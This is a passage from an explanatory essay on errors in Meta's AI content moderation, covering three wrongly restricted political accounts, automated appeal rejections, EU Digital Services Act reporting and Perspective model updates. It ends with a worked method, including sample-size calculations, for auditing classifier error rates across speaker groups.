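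Meta tests each model against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers and uses it only if it consistently does better than the existing system. This is sensible, but it can't reveal mistakes that the reviewers and the model share, which could include flagging posts that describe racism.

Some employees describe a much worse system. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises what they told the Guardian in November 2026. They said the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to about half their former size, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

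Employees whose colleagues have lost their jobs may judge the replacement system harshly, and they see individual failures rather than error rates. Meta relies on tests that nobody else can inspect. Both accounts could be accurate, because a system could be better on millions of simple posts but worse on the few that need local knowledge. Most contested opinions and reclaimed slurs need that knowledge.

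According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the previous rate. The true increase may be smaller, because the group can count only the cases it hears about and will hear about more as it becomes better known.

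### Three political accounts

In autumn 2026, Meta wrongly restricted the accounts of a protest coalition, a Senate candidate and a president, and blamed errors in its systems each time.

On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting and sharing. The next day Meta said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

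Ten days later Meta took down an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the campaign was posting from a rally at the time, a week before the election. Instagram cited its rules on "account integrity". The page was back by the next morning.

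In Brazil, Meta disabled President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Facebook page in September and restricted his campaign's advertising account. Meta gave Lula's party no reason, Cunha (2026) reports in *Meta Blocks President Lula’s Facebook Page and Campaign Ads*. Lula's campaign went to the electoral court, which ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied favouring anyone and promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising account within two hours. Prosecutors argued that Meta's explanation was less credible because the errors differed between candidates. But technical errors can easily affect two candidates unequally without anyone intending it, as the dialect tests showed for speakers of different varieties of English. Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, also later complained of unfair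 treatment.

All three cases involved politicians or activists on the left or opposed to President Trump, but three cases aren't enough to show that Meta's systems favour the right. They came to light because the accounts were prominent, and nobody has published how often Meta restricted comparable accounts on the other side. They are also poor evidence about toxicity classifiers. Meta's explanations concerned security, account integrity and, according to the Oversight Board (2026), fraud rules in Lula's case. Meta did not say in any of these explanations that software had mistaken a political opinion for abuse.

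These three mistakes show that an error rate doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. Meta corrected all three, and each would count no more than a wrongly deleted joke in a tally of wrongful actions. But a movement can lose much of its audience if its account is offline for 90 minutes on the day of a protest. The Oversight Board thought Meta's existing safeguards should have caught the No Kings error, and asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme in which people review decisions about important accounts before they take effect. Cross-check would help well-known campaigns, but not an ordinary user with the same opinions.

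Ordinary users depend on appeals, which a company can also automate. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion for fraud. A week later, it rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin says the rejection was automated, although Meta announced in March that people would make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts. Meta replied that older tools, not its new AI, had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about, but this does not explain why the appeals failed.

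### What the law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires most online platforms, apart from small companies, to report every year on their moderation. They must describe any automated system they use and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". They must also state how many users complained about decisions and how many decisions the platforms reversed. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The act also bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

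The breakdown by language would help reveal a fault like Perspective's high scores for German, but not a difference between dialects of one language. It also leaves out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of Europeans speak but are not official EU languages. The act does not require figures by race, religion, sexuality or political opinion. It sets no single formula for accuracy, so two platforms' figures may measure different things. The largest platforms must assess whether their systems create risks of discrimination, but they can do so without publishing an error rate for any group.

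Meta's DSA reports include the requests it received from EU governments, broken down by alleged violation and country. They also include removals that followed reports from users and from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority under the act. Outside the DSA, Meta publishes how much content it restored after removing it as hateful conduct. Meta does not break down any of these figures, or its worldwide precision, by demographic group. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a public measure of how well its enforcement works during elections, and the Board complains that Meta still has none.

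The denominator again affects how good the figures look. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives the company's counts for that quarter as more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram. Most of the items posted were photos, greetings and other content that systems were unlikely to flag, so the risk for someone who often writes about immigration or gender could be many times higher than the overall rate.

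Meta could publish more detailed figures without much difficulty. It already has people label its precision samples, often with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements, and it reports a range that reflects the sampling error. With larger samples, it could use the same method for each language and policy. Figures by speaker group would be harder to produce, because Meta would need to know which group each speaker belongs to.

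Removal figures also exclude posts that a platform leaves up but shows to fewer people. The DSA Observatory (2023) counts both this demotion and a platform's refusal to remove abuse as part of unequal moderation.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version of the model that the tester used. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. It announced updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them. Users could not keep an old version running.

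Hartmann and colleagues describe the effect of this on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce abuse. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent, which implies a drop from about 20,000 to about 10,000. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a published ranking of toxicity.

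A news site that kept its threshold at 0.8 throughout might have begun publishing many comments it used to reject, without anyone there deciding to. The new scores may well have been better, since the old version flagged many harmless sentences. But the comparison shows only that the classifications changed, not which ones were right or which groups benefited.

Retraining is still necessary, because people invent new slurs and codes. Operators should record which version they used for each decision, and vendors should let operators test a new version before it replaces the old one. Documentation can also omit limits that affect scores. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so an insult at the end of a long comment would not have affected the score.

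### How to run an audit

The auditor draws a random sample of everything people posted, including what the platform later removed. With only the removed posts, the auditor could measure what share of removals were correct but couldn't find the abuse that the platform missed. Wrongful removals would be missing from a sample of posts that are still visible. An outside auditor therefore needs the company's cooperation to get the removed posts. For each post, the auditor should record the classifier's score and the outcome after any user reports, human review and appeal. To compare speaker groups, the auditor could recruit users who state their own group and agree to share their posts. Volunteers may not be typical, but recruiting them is better than guessing race from dialect.

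Next, people label the posts under the written rule that applied at the time, without knowing what the platform decided. The labellers should know the dialects in the sample and differ in their political views. Where careful labellers still disagree, the auditor should keep their differing labels and report a range.

The auditor then calculates the false-positive and false-negative rates for each group, with confidence intervals. Small samples will miss important differences. Suppose the true false-positive rates are 4 per cent for one group and 2 per cent for another. The number of permitted posts needed from each group is approximately

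n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the groups do not differ, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when they do. With rates of 0.04 and 0.02,

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,137.

So the audit needs about 1,140 permitted posts per group. If the platform wrongly flagged 46 of one group's posts and 23 of the other's, the difference would be 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.6 to 3.4. With only 200 posts per group, 8 and 4 wrongful flags would give the same difference, but the interval would run from −1.3 to 5.3. The auditor could not then rule out that the platform wrongly flags both groups at the same rate.

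The auditor needs far more posts when errors are rarer. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent takes about 23,500 permitted posts per group, and rates this low are closer to what a large platform might have across all posts. An audit of posts about contested subjects can be smaller because errors are more common there, but its results apply only to those subjects. Several posts by one author also give the auditor less information than the same number by different authors, because the classifier may make the same mistake on all of them.

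False-negative rates take the most labelling to compare because forbidden posts are rare. To tell a false-negative rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent, the auditor needs about 290 forbidden posts per group. If 0.7 per cent of posts are forbidden, finding that many requires labelling about 41,000 posts per group. The auditor can reduce this work by labelling every high-scoring post and a random one in a hundred of the rest, then counting each post in that random sample as a hundred. But each forbidden post in the sample then counts as a hundred misses, so the confidence interval may be very wide.

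The auditor has to repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt, threshold or rule changes. The quickest check is to run the old and new systems on the same labelled posts and count the changed verdicts for each group. The auditor should also add recent posts, because a fixed set won't contain new slang or coded language and may eventually end up in a vendor's training data.

Finally, the auditor compares appeals. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups and restores 80 per cent of those whose authors appeal. If 40 per cent of the first group appeal and 10 per cent of the second do, the platform restores 320 of the first group's posts and 80 of the second's, leaving 680 and 920 down. The platform made the same number of mistakes about each group, but an auditor who counted only restored posts would find four times as many for the first. The auditor should also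 relabel a random sample of removals that nobody appealed, and have people who took no part in the original decisions recheck the appeals that the platform rejected.
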